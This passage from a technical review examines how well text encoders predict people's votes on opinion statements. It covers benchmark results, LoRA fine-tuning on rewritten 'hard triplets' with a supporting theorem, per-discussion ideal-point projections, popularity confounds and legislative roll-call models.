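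### Newer encoders and stance-aware encoders

Newer encoders have not solved the problem. Blair and colleagues compared 25 encoders on the ordinary triplets, and sentence-T5-XL, a design from 2022, scored highest at 65.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%. Voyage-4-large, which Voyage AI released in January 2026, scored 60.5%, about one point more than the company's previous large model.

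The ranking at the top is less certain than these averages suggest. Sentence-T5-XL's 2.3-point lead over the OpenAI encoder comes from the chatbot survey and the four smallest Polis datasets, which together have 49 test participants. On the other six datasets, the OpenAI encoder is ahead by an average of 0.4 points. Accuracy also depends more on the topic than on which of these two encoders is used. Both get about 80% of triplets right in the first abortion survey and about 58% in Bowling Green.

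Two of the lowest scores came from encoders that accept instructions. Blair and colleagues instructed Stella-en-1.5B and an encoder built on Qwen2-1.5B to find statements with the same stance and underlying values. Stella scored 52.7% and the Qwen2 encoder 53.8%. The Qwen2 encoder scored the same with its standard instruction for web search. Both encoders are fairly small, but Sparacino and colleagues got a similar result with the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is not among the 25.

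The 25 also include two encoders trained to recognise opposing views. StanceAware-SBERT (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) averaged 58.5%, and BGE-SparseCL (Xu et al., 2024), a system for finding contradictions, averaged 57.2%. Neither came close to sentence-T5-XL's average, although StanceAware-SBERT did better on the Seattle minimum wage, with 68.1% against 60.7%. On chatbot personalization, StanceAware-SBERT scored only 36.4%. The gap between the two topics may arise because a minimum wage has clear supporters and opponents, whereas statements about how chatbots should adapt to their users can differ in emphasis without taking opposite sides.

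Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, examine this limitation using views on hunting. Two views can be equally far from a person's own on a scale from "against" to "for" but disagree with that person about different things. They therefore recorded separate stances on five concepts, such as hunters and outdoor activity. This separated 364 views from Debate.org into 35 distinct positions, compared with the five allowed by the single scale.

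In their experiment with 63 people, a dialogue system used one of the two representations to choose which views to show. With the finer one, people saw an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance, compared with 11.0 with the other. They did not justify the views more fully or reconstruct them more accurately. When used to predict agreement, an encoder may therefore separate supporters from opponents but still be unable to tell which of several supportive statements a person would endorse.

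Within one topic, labelled examples can make stance easier to extract. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses standard encoders to classify texts as for or against a position. For each topic, it averages the embeddings of human-written texts on each side, then checks which average a new text is closer to. Both averages contain the topic and its common vocabulary, so comparing them cancels much of the effect of wording. On abortion, accuracy held up when the averages came from one dataset and the texts to classify came from another dataset with a different format.

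Scores from a stance-aware encoder can still be rough. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) used one to track the opinions that AI agents expressed about climate change. In a check on 100 messages, the encoder's scores correlated only moderately with ratings by the paper's authors.

Fine-tuning can make an encoder far more sensitive to stance, but may also make it less sensitive to topic. Sparacino and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on triplets in which the negative addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of retrieved arguments that took the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%. On another set of arguments, written by GPT-5, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse" and attribute it to using only on-topic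 negatives.

To correct this, they drew two-thirds of the negatives from arguments about other claims. They replaced half of the rest with arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to reverse their stance while keeping much of their wording. On their general evaluation set, the share of Qwen's results that took the right side of the wrong claim fell from 11.7% to 7.8%, and 84.5% of its results had both the right claim and the right side. For the smaller BGE-Large, the share of results about the wrong claim fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, but the share on the wrong side nearly doubled, to 23.2%.

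## Training on rewritten statements that separate stance from wording

Blair and colleagues used hard triplets for training as well as testing. They had language models write thousands of new ones and used a sample to fine-tune sentence-T5-XL, the best of the 25 standard encoders on ordinary triplets. They call the method decorrelated preference tuning because its triplets break the usual correlation between people's views and their wording. It produces one encoder for all topics, and training takes less than 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

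### Writing the triplets

Blair and colleagues assembled 2,000 political and social issues from Kialo, a debating site, and from the data behind the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep issues on which people's positions reflect their values, and to drop factual questions, lifestyle choices and matters on which nearly everyone agrees. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five opinions on each issue in the style of forum posts, spaced evenly from strong support to strong opposition and averaging about 25 words.

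GPT-4o turned these opinions into triplets using the same prompt as for the hard test triplets. In the prompt's example, the anchor states that renewable energy must come before everything else. The distractor reuses most of the wording but states that renewable energy should not have that priority. The match states that dependence on fossil fuels is the greatest threat and that the government should act on clean power. The pool contains 10,000 triplets.

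Even the example is a little loose, since someone who favours renewables because they are cheap might not see fossil fuels as the greatest threat. The middle opinion on each issue is harder, because Claude was instructed to make it "genuinely ambivalent", and an ambivalent view has no obvious opposite for GPT-4o to write.

Language models wrote every opinion and rewrite in these training triplets, and the labels reflect what GPT-4o treats as the same or the opposite stance. Blair and colleagues used human votes only to select and test the model. They used a validation group's votes to choose the learning rate, the number of triplets and the size of the update from a grid of 100 combinations, then tested the chosen encoder on other participants. Both groups took part in the same 11 discussions, so the settings may suit those discussions slightly better than new ones. The effect is probably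 small, because the votes were used to choose only three settings.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Sentence-T5-XL is the encoder half of the language model T5-3B and represents each text with 768 numbers, according to Sentence Transformers' model card, *sentence-t5-xl*. Training all of its weights on a few hundred short triplets could easily damage its existing abilities. Blair and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed in *LoRA* to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources.

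Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying vectors by large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B has 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 1,000 columns, so the correction has 32,000 numbers to train. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can act along, and α sets the correction's scale. Hu and colleagues start with every entry of B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the correction.

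Blair and colleagues chose r = 16 and α = 48, which multiplies the correction by 3. They applied it to the query and value matrices in the encoder's attention layers. Query matrices help determine how much each word's vector depends on the other words, and value matrices determine what information passes between them. The loss for a triplet is

L = log(1 + exp(−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)))),

the Bradley-Terry loss with cosine similarity in place of utility. Each run draws 750 triplets at random from the pool and goes through them once in batches of 16. It adjusts A and B after each batch, which makes 46 adjustments, or gradient steps.

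The effect on a single triplet can be slight. In the earlier example about religion and politics, the untuned encoder gives the match a similarity of 0.82 and the distractor 0.87, for a loss of 0.72. The tuned encoder gives them 0.81 and 0.79, for a loss of 0.68. The match now ranks higher by only 0.02, but triplet accuracy counts this the same as a large margin.

### Why hard triplets reduce the weight on wording

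Blair and colleagues prove a theorem about the direction in which hard triplets push a scorer. The cosine margin of a triplet is the sum of a stance part, m_S, and a wording part, m_W. Suppose a scorer multiplies the wording part by a weight λ, so that its margin is m_S + λ m_W. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1, and a scorer that ignores wording has λ = 0. The expected loss is

R(λ) = E[log(1 + exp(−(m_S + λ m_W)))],

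where E is the average over all the triplets that the procedure could generate.

The theorem has one condition. Among triplets with the same stance components a_S, p_S and n_S, the average of m_W must never be positive, and for some stance components it must be negative. In other words, once stance is fixed, wording does not help the match on average and sometimes favours the distractor. Theorem 1 states that, under this condition,

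R(λ) < R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Any reduction in the weight on wording, even to zero, therefore lowers the loss. This also holds if the scorer reweights the stance directions in a fixed way.

The proof uses the slope of R,

R′(λ) = E[−m_W / (1 + exp(m_S + λ m_W))].

At λ = 0, the denominator depends only on stance. It is the same for all triplets that share their stance components, so only the average of m_W within each such group affects the slope. That average is negative for some groups and positive for none, so the slope at λ = 0 is positive. Because log(1 + exp(−u)) is convex in u and m_S + λ m_W is linear in λ, R is convex in λ and its slope never decreases as λ grows. R therefore increases from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

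In the earlier two-coordinate example, with the anchor at (0.6, 0.8), the stance part of the margin is 0.72 and the wording part is −1.28.

| Weight on wording (λ) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.23 |

The theorem covers only the first three rows, but its proof also explains the fourth. The slope is positive at zero, so the loss keeps falling as the weight drops below zero. An encoder trained long enough on hard triplets would learn to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

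This would be harmful on ordinary data, where people who agree often use the same words. Suppose one statement repeats the anchor exactly, at (0.6, 0.8), and another opposes it in different words, at (−0.6, −0.8). The stance part of the margin is still 0.72, but the wording part is now +1.28. With λ = −0.5 the margin is only 0.08. With λ = −1 it is −0.56, and the scorer ranks the opposing statement above a copy of the person's own.

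Blair and colleagues stop training early for this reason. They can't use the loss on hard triplets to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling after wording has stopped having any effect. They stop at 750 triplets because that did better on the validation votes than 1,000 or 2,000.

The theorem applies when the encoder is fixed and only a single weight varies. Fine-tuning in the experiment changes the encoder itself, which can move texts in ways that changing one weight cannot. The theorem also concerns only the loss on hard triplets, so it does not guarantee better predictions of real votes.

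Raising the correction's rank too far also lowered accuracy. In single runs at each rank, accuracy on ordinary triplets was 67.6% at rank 4, peaked at 68.7% at rank 16, and fell to 63.8% at rank 64, below the untuned encoder's 65.2%. Blair and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity of a higher-rank correction begins to overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining.

Sparacino and colleagues measured a comparable side effect in their own work, where fine-tuning made the encoders less sensitive to topic. They deleted the words of a query one at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed the query's similarity to an argument. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the words of the claim accounted for 75.2% of the total change before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards. Blair and colleagues' triplet tests would probably miss such a shift, because both statements in an ordinary triplet come from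 the same discussion, and both rewrites in a hard triplet are about the same issue.

One of their variants, which uses the contrastive loss, might protect against neglect of topic. It treats the matches of the other 15 anchors in a batch as additional negatives, and most of those would be about other issues. Its accuracy on ordinary triplets was 68.6%, almost identical to the 68.7% of the Bradley-Terry loss in the same comparison. The choice of loss therefore doesn't explain the improvement over the untuned encoder, and penalising neglect of topic might reduce accuracy very little.

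### A large gain on hard triplets and a small one on votes

Blair and colleagues applied the method to four encoders, choosing the learning rate and number of triplets separately for each. The figures for the tuned encoders are averages over five training runs.

| Encoder | Ordinary, untuned | Ordinary, tuned | Hard, untuned | Hard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
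| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

All four improve on both tests, and tuned sentence-T5-XL averages higher on ordinary triplets than any of the 25 standard encoders. But BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still choose the distractor about seven times in ten. The gains are also far smaller on votes than on rewritten text. E5-large improves much more than sentence-T5-XL on hard triplets, by 52 points, but less than it on ordinary ones.

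The results for sentence-T5-XL differ widely between datasets. The last column below gives the average change when every participant counts equally, however many triplets they contribute.

| Topic | Test participants | Untuned | Tuned | Change per participant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 30 | 81.1% | 81.8% | +6.4 |
| Abortion, second survey | 30 | 70.5% | 76.4% | +6.2 |
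| Chatbot personalization | 30 | 69.7% | 65.9% | +0.4 |
| Campus protests | 90 | 65.8% | 67.5% | +2.2 |
| Foreign intervention | 87 | 61.1% | 65.6% | +1.1 |
| Right to assemble | 89 | 69.9% | 69.5% | +1.0 |
| Seattle minimum wage | 4 | 60.7% | 69.8% | +2.6 |
| Bowling Green | 67 | 57.6% | 65.1% | +0.7 |
| Brexit | 4 | 56.4% | 68.4% | +2.1 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 6 | 55.5% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
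| Universal basic income | 5 | 69.2% | 61.9% | +3.0 |

In the main comparison, which counts triplets, the untuned encoder does better than the tuned one on chatbot personalization, the right to assemble and universal basic income. The four smallest Polis discussions, which have 19 test participants in total, account for more than half of the total gain. The average improvement is 3.4 points across all eleven datasets, but 2.3 points without these four.

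Tuning raises mean accuracy across the 442 test participants by 2.0 points, from 65.6% to 67.6%, and the median gain is 0.9 points. It improves predictions for 51.6% of participants, worsens them for 31.2% and makes no difference for the rest. Some of the declines will be due to chance, since many survey participants contribute only a few triplets. Even so, the tuned encoder probably represents a sizeable minority of people slightly worse.

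On the Bowling Green data, tuning adds 7.5 points when averaged over triplets but only 0.7 when averaged over participants, so most of the benefit probably went to people who voted on a great many statements. This difference in weighting is unlikely to explain the opposite gap in the first abortion survey, where nobody contributes more than ten triplets. The per-participant figures come from a single training run, and results on small datasets may vary considerably between runs.

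The overall gain is statistically significant across participants (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹), but it is significant on only five of the 11 datasets taken separately. Blair and colleagues also report a test on individual triplets that finds a significant difference on ten of the 11, but it treats triplets as independent even though one person's votes can generate thousands of them. A significant difference is also not necessarily an improvement, since the ten include the right to assemble and universal basic income, where the untuned encoder does better in the main comparison.

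### What makes a triplet useful

Each hard triplet is difficult because the match avoids the anchor's words and the distractor copies them. To find out how much each difficulty contributes, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o also write an easy match, which nearly copies the anchor, and an easy distractor, which opposes the anchor in different words. They then trained sentence-T5-XL on each combination of match and distractor, using the same 2,000 anchors and settings. The table also gives the average word overlap between each kind of rewrite and its anchor.

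| Training triplets | Match overlap | Distractor overlap | Ordinary | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard | 12% | 70% | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Only the distractor hard | 91% | 70% | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Only the match hard | 12% | 12% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Both easy | 91% | 12% | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

The full construction, which makes both the match and the distractor hard, does best on both tests, so making only one of them hard is not enough. The hard distractor contributes more than the hard match. When both rewrites closely follow the anchor's wording, they differ in nearly nothing but stance, and training on such pairs produces almost all of the gain on hard triplets.

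The bottom two rows fit the theoretical explanation poorly. In easy triplets, wording strongly favours the match, the reverse of what Theorem 1 requires, yet training on them still raises accuracy on hard triplets by 23 points. More than two-thirds of the improvement on that test therefore doesn't require any conflict between stance and wording. A likely reason is that every version of the triplets trains the encoder to separate opposite stances, which can strengthen the stance part of the margin regardless of the wording part. The theorem does not cover this effect because it holds the stance part fixed.

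The conflict between stance and wording matters more on ordinary triplets, since training on easy triplets slightly reduces accuracy there. That comparison may understate the value of easy triplets, because it uses settings chosen for hard ones. In a separate experiment, Blair and colleagues trained an encoder on 2,000 triplets in which stance and wording go together, as they usually do in real discussions, and used the validation votes to choose new settings. This encoder scored 67.0% on ordinary triplets and 59.3% on hard ones. So about half of the 3.4-point gain on votes seems to come from training on stance at all, and the other half from making stance and wording conflict.

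### Other generators and wrong labels

GPT-4o generated both the training triplets and the hard test triplets from the same prompt, so the encoder might have learned GPT-4o's writing style instead of stance. To check, Blair and colleagues produced new training rewrites of the same 2,000 anchors with two other prompts, with GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy on the hard test triplets stayed between 79.2% and 80.6%. An encoder trained on Claude's rewrites got 80.3% of GPT-4o's test triplets right, so one model's style is unlikely to explain the accuracy. However, the generators are all language models and may share biases about what counts as the opposite of an opinion.

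Accuracy on ordinary triplets ranged from 67.6% to 68.5%. The two lowest scores came from GPT-4o-mini and from a short prompt without an example. Their distractors shared about 55% of their words with the anchor, compared with 70% for the original prompt. This fits the finding that votes become easier to predict when wording and stance conflict more in the training data.

Blair and colleagues also damaged the labels deliberately, swapping the match and the distractor in a random share of the 750 training triplets.

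| Labels swapped | Ordinary | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 17.3% |

A few mistakes by GPT-4o would therefore do little harm. The 50% row also serves as a control, because the encoder trains on the same texts for the same number of steps but with labels that carry no information. Its accuracy barely differs from the untuned encoder's, so exposure to political opinions alone doesn't produce the gain. These swaps are random, though, and real mistakes may be systematic. If GPT-4o always got the opposite of ambivalent views wrong, for example, the errors would all bias the encoder in the same direction for that type of opinion.

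The last row shows that, after training on mostly reversed labels, the encoder picks the distractor in more than four out of five hard triplets but still gets 61.2% of ordinary ones right. An encoder can therefore predict votes better than chance even if it usually follows wording over stance when the two conflict sharply. This is consistent with standard encoders getting most of their accuracy on ordinary discussions from wording, but does not prove it, because a weak stance signal could remain and decide the easier cases.

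### The remaining errors

Tuned sentence-T5-XL still gets nearly a third of ordinary triplets wrong. Blair and colleagues took 913 of these errors, at most five from any one participant, and had GPT-4o sort them into six categories.

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Surface similarity | 61.0% |
| Too little information in the participant's text | 20.5% |
| Subtle difference in values | 16.9% |
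| Both statements plausible | 1.1% |
| Mismatch of style | 0.3% |
| None of these | 0.2% |

Blair and colleagues take the 61% as a sign that better hard triplets could bring further gains. But GPT-4o classified only the encoder's errors, which weakens this evidence. In many triplets that the encoder orders correctly, the rejected statement may also share more words with the anchor than the preferred one does. Without classifying those triplets too, it's hard to tell how often surface similarity caused the errors.

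None of the named categories covers participants whose votes conflict with what they wrote. Gelauff's estimate that Polis authors would reject 18.5% of their own statements suggests such cases are not rare, at least on that platform. GPT-4o would have had to put these cases under "none of these", which it hardly used, or under a named category that didn't fit.

Errors caused by too little text are concentrated in Polis discussions, where people write short comments. Such errors make up 73% of all errors in Bowling Green and 6% in the three surveys. If a participant has written only that the city needs better roads, no encoder can predict from that text how they will vote on schools or policing. Blair and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging participants to write more or helping them express their preferences.

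## Learning a projection from votes on one topic

The tuned encoder works on any topic without votes, but deliberation platforms usually have votes on the topic at hand. Blair and colleagues' second method uses those votes to learn a separate projection for each discussion. It leaves sentence-T5-XL unchanged and reduces the encoder's 768 numbers to about 20. In the smaller space, a participant's own text should lie closer to the statements they accept than to those they reject. The projection is learned only from other people's votes, so it can also place someone who has written an opinion but hasn't voted yet.

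### What each term of the score does

Let a be the embedding of a participant's text and x the embedding of a statement. The map is a matrix L with 20 rows and 768 columns, and the score is

U = −‖La − Lx‖² = 2 (La) · (Lx) − ‖Lx‖² − ‖La‖².

This is the ideal-point utility, with La as the participant's ideal point. Each of the 20 new coordinates is a weighted sum of the 768 old ones, so L can magnify some directions of the encoder's space and discard others. Training adjusts L's 15,360 weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on participants' votes.

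The first term raises the utility of a statement that lies in the same direction as the participant's text. The second depends only on the statement and lowers its utility equally for every participant. The third is the same for every statement a participant compares, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

In the earlier example about cars, the resident's ideal point was (1, 0.5), the exemption for disabled drivers was at (0.5, 1) and "Leave the streets as they are" was at (−0.5, 0.5). The first term is 2.0 for the exemption and −0.5 for leaving the streets alone, a difference of 2.5. The second term is −1.25 for the exemption and −0.5 for leaving the streets alone, because the exemption is farther from the origin. This reduces the difference by 0.75 to 1.75, which matches the difference in utility found before.

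### Accuracy on votes and on hard triplets

For each of the 11 datasets, Blair and colleagues divided the participants into training, validation and test groups, chose the settings on the validation group and trained five times. The projection averages 77.6% accuracy on the test participants' triplets, compared with 65.2% for the untuned encoder's cosine similarity and 68.6% for the tuned encoder's. The last column below shows the results when the projection starts from the tuned encoder instead.

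| Topic | Statements | Untuned cosine | Projection | Projection of tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 5 | 81.1% | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Abortion, second survey | 10 | 70.5% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Chatbot personalization | 6 | 69.7% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Campus protests | 1,011 | 65.8% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| Foreign intervention | 764 | 61.1% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Right to assemble | 1,274 | 69.9% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
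| Seattle minimum wage | 29 | 60.7% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Bowling Green | 607 | 57.6% | 72.2% | 73.9% |
| Brexit | 50 | 56.4% | 83.4% | 91.5% |
| Canadian electoral reform | 151 | 55.5% | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| Universal basic income | 51 | 69.2% | 78.4% | 72.1% |

The projection beats the untuned encoder on every topic. As with tuning, the four smallest Polis discussions account for about half of the average gain, but the other seven datasets still gain 9.4 points on average.

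The projection also gets 81.1% of hard triplets right, although it was trained on none. In the triplet about religion and politics, which the untuned encoder gets wrong, the cosine similarity after projection is 0.99 for the match and −0.74 for the distractor. A linear map can only reweight information already in an embedding, so the untuned embeddings must encode the change from "legal" to "illegal", even though it hardly affects their cosine similarity.

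### How many dimensions and how many votes

The number of rows in L, its rank, sets the number of dimensions in the new space.

| Rank | Ordinary triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 80.3% |

Even a projection to a single dimension predicts votes more accurately than the tuned encoder with all 768 dimensions. Accuracy levels off at around rank 20, and rank 10 is almost as good.

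At rank 20, the method needs only about 50 labelled triplets per topic to outperform the tuned encoder on average. Nine people could supply that many if each gave six, like the resident in the first example. Gains stop at about 1,000 triplets, though this may partly be because some of the datasets are small. The first abortion survey and the chatbot and Seattle datasets each have at most about 1,100 triplets, including those from validation and test participants, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a larger sample.

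### Testing the ideal-point form

The score is based on the assumptions that the map is linear, that the same map applies to people's texts and to statements, and that utility depends on distance. Blair and colleagues relaxed each assumption in turn.

| Scorer | Ordinary triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal-point projection | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Nonlinear map (a small neural network) | 73.5% | 66.5% |
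| Separate maps for people and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product, (La) · (Lx), in place of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The nonlinear map does worse on both tests. A neural network can closely approximate a linear map, so the nonlinear map probably does worse because it overfits the training votes, as Blair and colleagues suggest. That is a good reason to use a linear map with this amount of data, but it doesn't show that preferences are a linear function of the embedding.

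The other three scorers are within a point of each other on votes. The evidence for a shared map and for distance therefore comes from the hard triplets, whose texts nobody voted on. Relaxing either assumption there lowers the score by more than seven points. Blair and colleagues suggest that distance does better because the statement-only term, −‖Lx‖², captures a statement's quality. This fits poorly with their breakdown of the hard triplets, where the statement-only term is higher for the distractor on average in nine of the 11 datasets. The correct rankings must therefore come mainly from the first term. The statement-only term might still help indirectly, by changing which directions L picks out during training.

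The results also provide little evidence about Coombs's original restriction on how people can rank things. The restriction is strong on a line, but five statements in four or more dimensions, or ten in nine or more, can usually be placed so that every possible ranking has an ideal point. The three surveys have at most ten statements each, so with 20 dimensions the distance rule need not exclude any ranking. For these surveys, the experiment tests whether a person's text can be mapped to a suitable position, not whether people's rankings obey an ideal-point model.

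### Projecting the tuned encoder

Fitting the projection to the tuned encoder raises accuracy on hard triplets from 81.1% to 87.4%. Average accuracy on votes barely changes, from 77.6% to 78.0%. Without the Brexit discussion, which has four test participants, it would fall slightly instead of rising.

Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to information about wording that remains in the projection. They chose the projection's settings for accuracy on real votes, and people who agree often write alike, so a few of its 20 dimensions may encode wording rather than stance. These dimensions raise accuracy on ordinary triplets but lower it on hard ones. Tuning the encoder first weakens the wording signal, which gives the projection better directions to use.

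To support this, they measured the angles between the two projections' directions. Averaged over the datasets, the cosine is 0.95 for the best-matched pair of directions, 0.80 for the median pair and 0.17 for the worst-matched. The projections share most of their directions, but each has a few nearly at right angles to anything in the other. We would expect this if the explanation is right, but the angles don't show whether the unshared directions capture wording.

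A second piece of evidence comes from eight datasets, where the first term of the score favours the match by 1.8 to 5.9 times as much after tuning as before. These ratios are hard to interpret, because doubling every weight in L would quadruple the term without changing any rankings. A simpler reason to expect improvement is that the tuned encoder had already trained on triplets written with the same prompt as the hard test. A better test would be to remove the unshared directions from the untuned encoder's projection. If those directions encode wording, the untuned encoder's accuracy on hard triplets should rise.

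### How much could be popularity

The training and test sets have different participants but can include the same statements. In the first abortion survey, all participants rated the same five statements. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular statement in each pair. A scorer that ranked the five by popularity would then get 70% of the triplets right without using anyone's written opinion. The paper reports no popularity-only baseline, so it's unclear how much of the 77.6% depends on what participants wrote.

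The projection can certainly learn popularity. If m is the average position of all participants' texts, a statement's average utility across participants is

−‖Lx − m‖² − s²,

where s² is the mean squared distance of the participants' texts from m and is the same for every statement. Training can therefore reflect popularity by moving well-liked statements towards m and disliked ones away from it. Dropping the statement-only term doesn't prevent this. The average inner-product score is m · (Lx), which also differs between statements, so the 77.9% in that row of the table can't rule out a large role for popularity.

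The map cannot have memorised the popularity of the texts in hard triplets, because those texts are new, but it could still have learned which side of a debate is more popular. If 80% of the anchors in a discussion take one side, a scorer that always prefers that side, regardless of who wrote the anchor, will rank 80% of the hard triplets correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for people with minority views would show whether this happens.

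The differences between datasets are inconclusive. Foreign intervention and the right to assemble gain least from the projection, at five to six points. Remesh showed each participant only a sample of the hundreds of statements in these discussions, which makes each statement's popularity harder to learn. But participants in the campus protests discussion also saw only a sample, and that dataset gains 11 points. Blair and colleagues also find that similarity correlates more strongly with survey ratings in the projected space than in the untuned encoder's space, but popular statements raise that correlation too.

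Adding a baseline with one learned score per statement, and a test that holds out statements as well as participants, would help show whether the scorer has learned more than which statements are popular. This matters for pluralistic alignment because a scorer that has learned only popularity gives everyone the same ranking. Like a single reward model, it would make most of its mistakes on people in the minority.

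### Ideal points from legislators' votes and words

Political scientists who study legislatures have long needed to separate ideology from popularity, since many bills pass easily whatever their content. *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, working paper 1983, journal article 1985) placed US senators on a line using only their recorded votes, or roll calls. Each roll call has two points on the same line, one for "yea" and one for "nay". A senator's utility for each point falls with its distance from the senator, and a random error allows for votes for the farther point.

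With one dimension, the model correctly classified about 80% of individual votes from 1979 to 1981. Poole and Rosenthal compared this with a simple rule under which liberals always take the liberal side and conservatives the conservative side. The model was more accurate than this rule by about 10 percentage points overall and 13 near the centre. It was only slightly more accurate at the extremes, where Ted Kennedy and Jesse Helms voted predictably.

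They also used a measure that takes account of lopsided votes:

(votes on the losing side − the model's errors) / votes on the losing side.

If a bill passes by 60 to 40 and the model misclassifies 10 senators, the result is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. A model that predicts everyone will vote with the majority scores zero. An analogous measure for triplets would compare the projection's 22.4% error rate with that of a popularity ranking. The projection would remove 55% of the popularity ranking's errors if that ranking got half the triplets right, but only 25% if it got 70% right.

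Later models give popularity its own term. In the version that Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, use as a benchmark, the probability that a lawmaker at x votes for a bill is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + xη))).

Here η, the bill's polarity, determines how much support depends on ideology, and α is its popularity with everyone. Both correspond to terms in the projection's score. With squared distance on a line, if "yea" is at y and "nay" is at z, the difference in utility for a lawmaker at x is 2x(y − z) + z² − y². Only the first term depends on the lawmaker. For a bill that everyone likes equally, that term must vanish, so y = z, but then the whole difference is zero. A single line therefore can't exactly represent popularity that is independent of ideology, but adding a second dimension makes this possible if all the lawmakers share the same position on it.

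The projection's 20 dimensions are hard to compare with the few that legislatures seem to need. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) analysed roll calls from 1789 to 1985 and found one dominant dimension, with a weaker second one at times. Senators' positions come from hundreds of their own votes, whereas the projection starts from text. Some of its dimensions may record popularity or wording, and others may be needed to extract a single opinion from varied prose, so the 20 dimensions don't imply that Polis and Remesh participants disagree in 20 different ways.

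A central position can also be misleading, because it doesn't distinguish a consistent moderate from someone whose votes don't fit the line. The one-dimensional model predicted Senator William Proxmire's votes less well than coin flips would. Poole and Rosenthal note that it placed him in the centre because that is the best position for someone who seems to vote at random.

Researchers can estimate ideal points from text, without any votes. *Computational Measurement of Political Positions* (Parschan, 2025) reviews two decades of such methods for speeches, party manifestos and social media. Vafa and colleagues' model finds the topics in a collection of texts and estimates how word choice on each topic shifts with the author's position. On immigration, liberal senators tend to mention "Dreamers" and conservative senators "homeland security". The model's positions correlated with those estimated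 from roll-call votes at 0.79 to 0.88 for speeches in four Senates and at 0.94 for tweets from one Senate.

These correlations are high partly because the two parties are far apart, and individual senators can still be misplaced. Deb Fischer, a Republican, was the 11th most extreme senator by votes but only the 43rd by tweets, because she often tweeted about equal pay for women. Votes can also misplace a senator. Bernie Sanders opposed a bill to limit government surveillance because it did not go far enough, and 30 Republicans voted with him, mostly because they wanted no limits, so the roll-call model moved him to the right.

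The model rated Jeff Sessions, a conservative, as moderate based on his speeches. One of the speeches that most influenced this estimate was an attack on DACA, an Obama-era programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. The model predicted that a senator at the liberal extreme would use the word "DACA" about once in such a speech and one at the conservative extreme almost never, so naming the programme moved Sessions towards the centre. The model counts words without regard to their order and does not distinguish criticism from support. Sessions's speech has the same conflict between stance and wording as a hard triplet, although it was not written by a language model.

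## Predicting votes from other votes, or by asking a language model

*Polis* (2021), by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describes a system that builds its map of opinion from the table of who voted how. The system doesn't process the text of the statements, so it can't confuse mentioning DACA with supporting it, and it ran in Traditional Chinese with no changes. Other systems use a language model to help fill in missing votes in such a table, or ask the model how a given person would vote. All of these methods are alternatives to a trained statement space.

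### Polis's map of votes

Polis records an "agree" vote as +1, a "disagree" vote as −1 and a pass as 0. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, but a smaller table is enough to show the steps.

| | Close more streets to cars | Widen the ring road | Move the market to Sunday | Repair the pavements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cleo | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
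| Dev | −1 | +1 | −1 | not seen |

Polis first fills in Dev's missing vote with the average of the other votes on that statement, which is +1. It then subtracts each column's average from every vote in it. The first three columns average zero, so they don't change, but the pavement column, now all +1, becomes all zeros.

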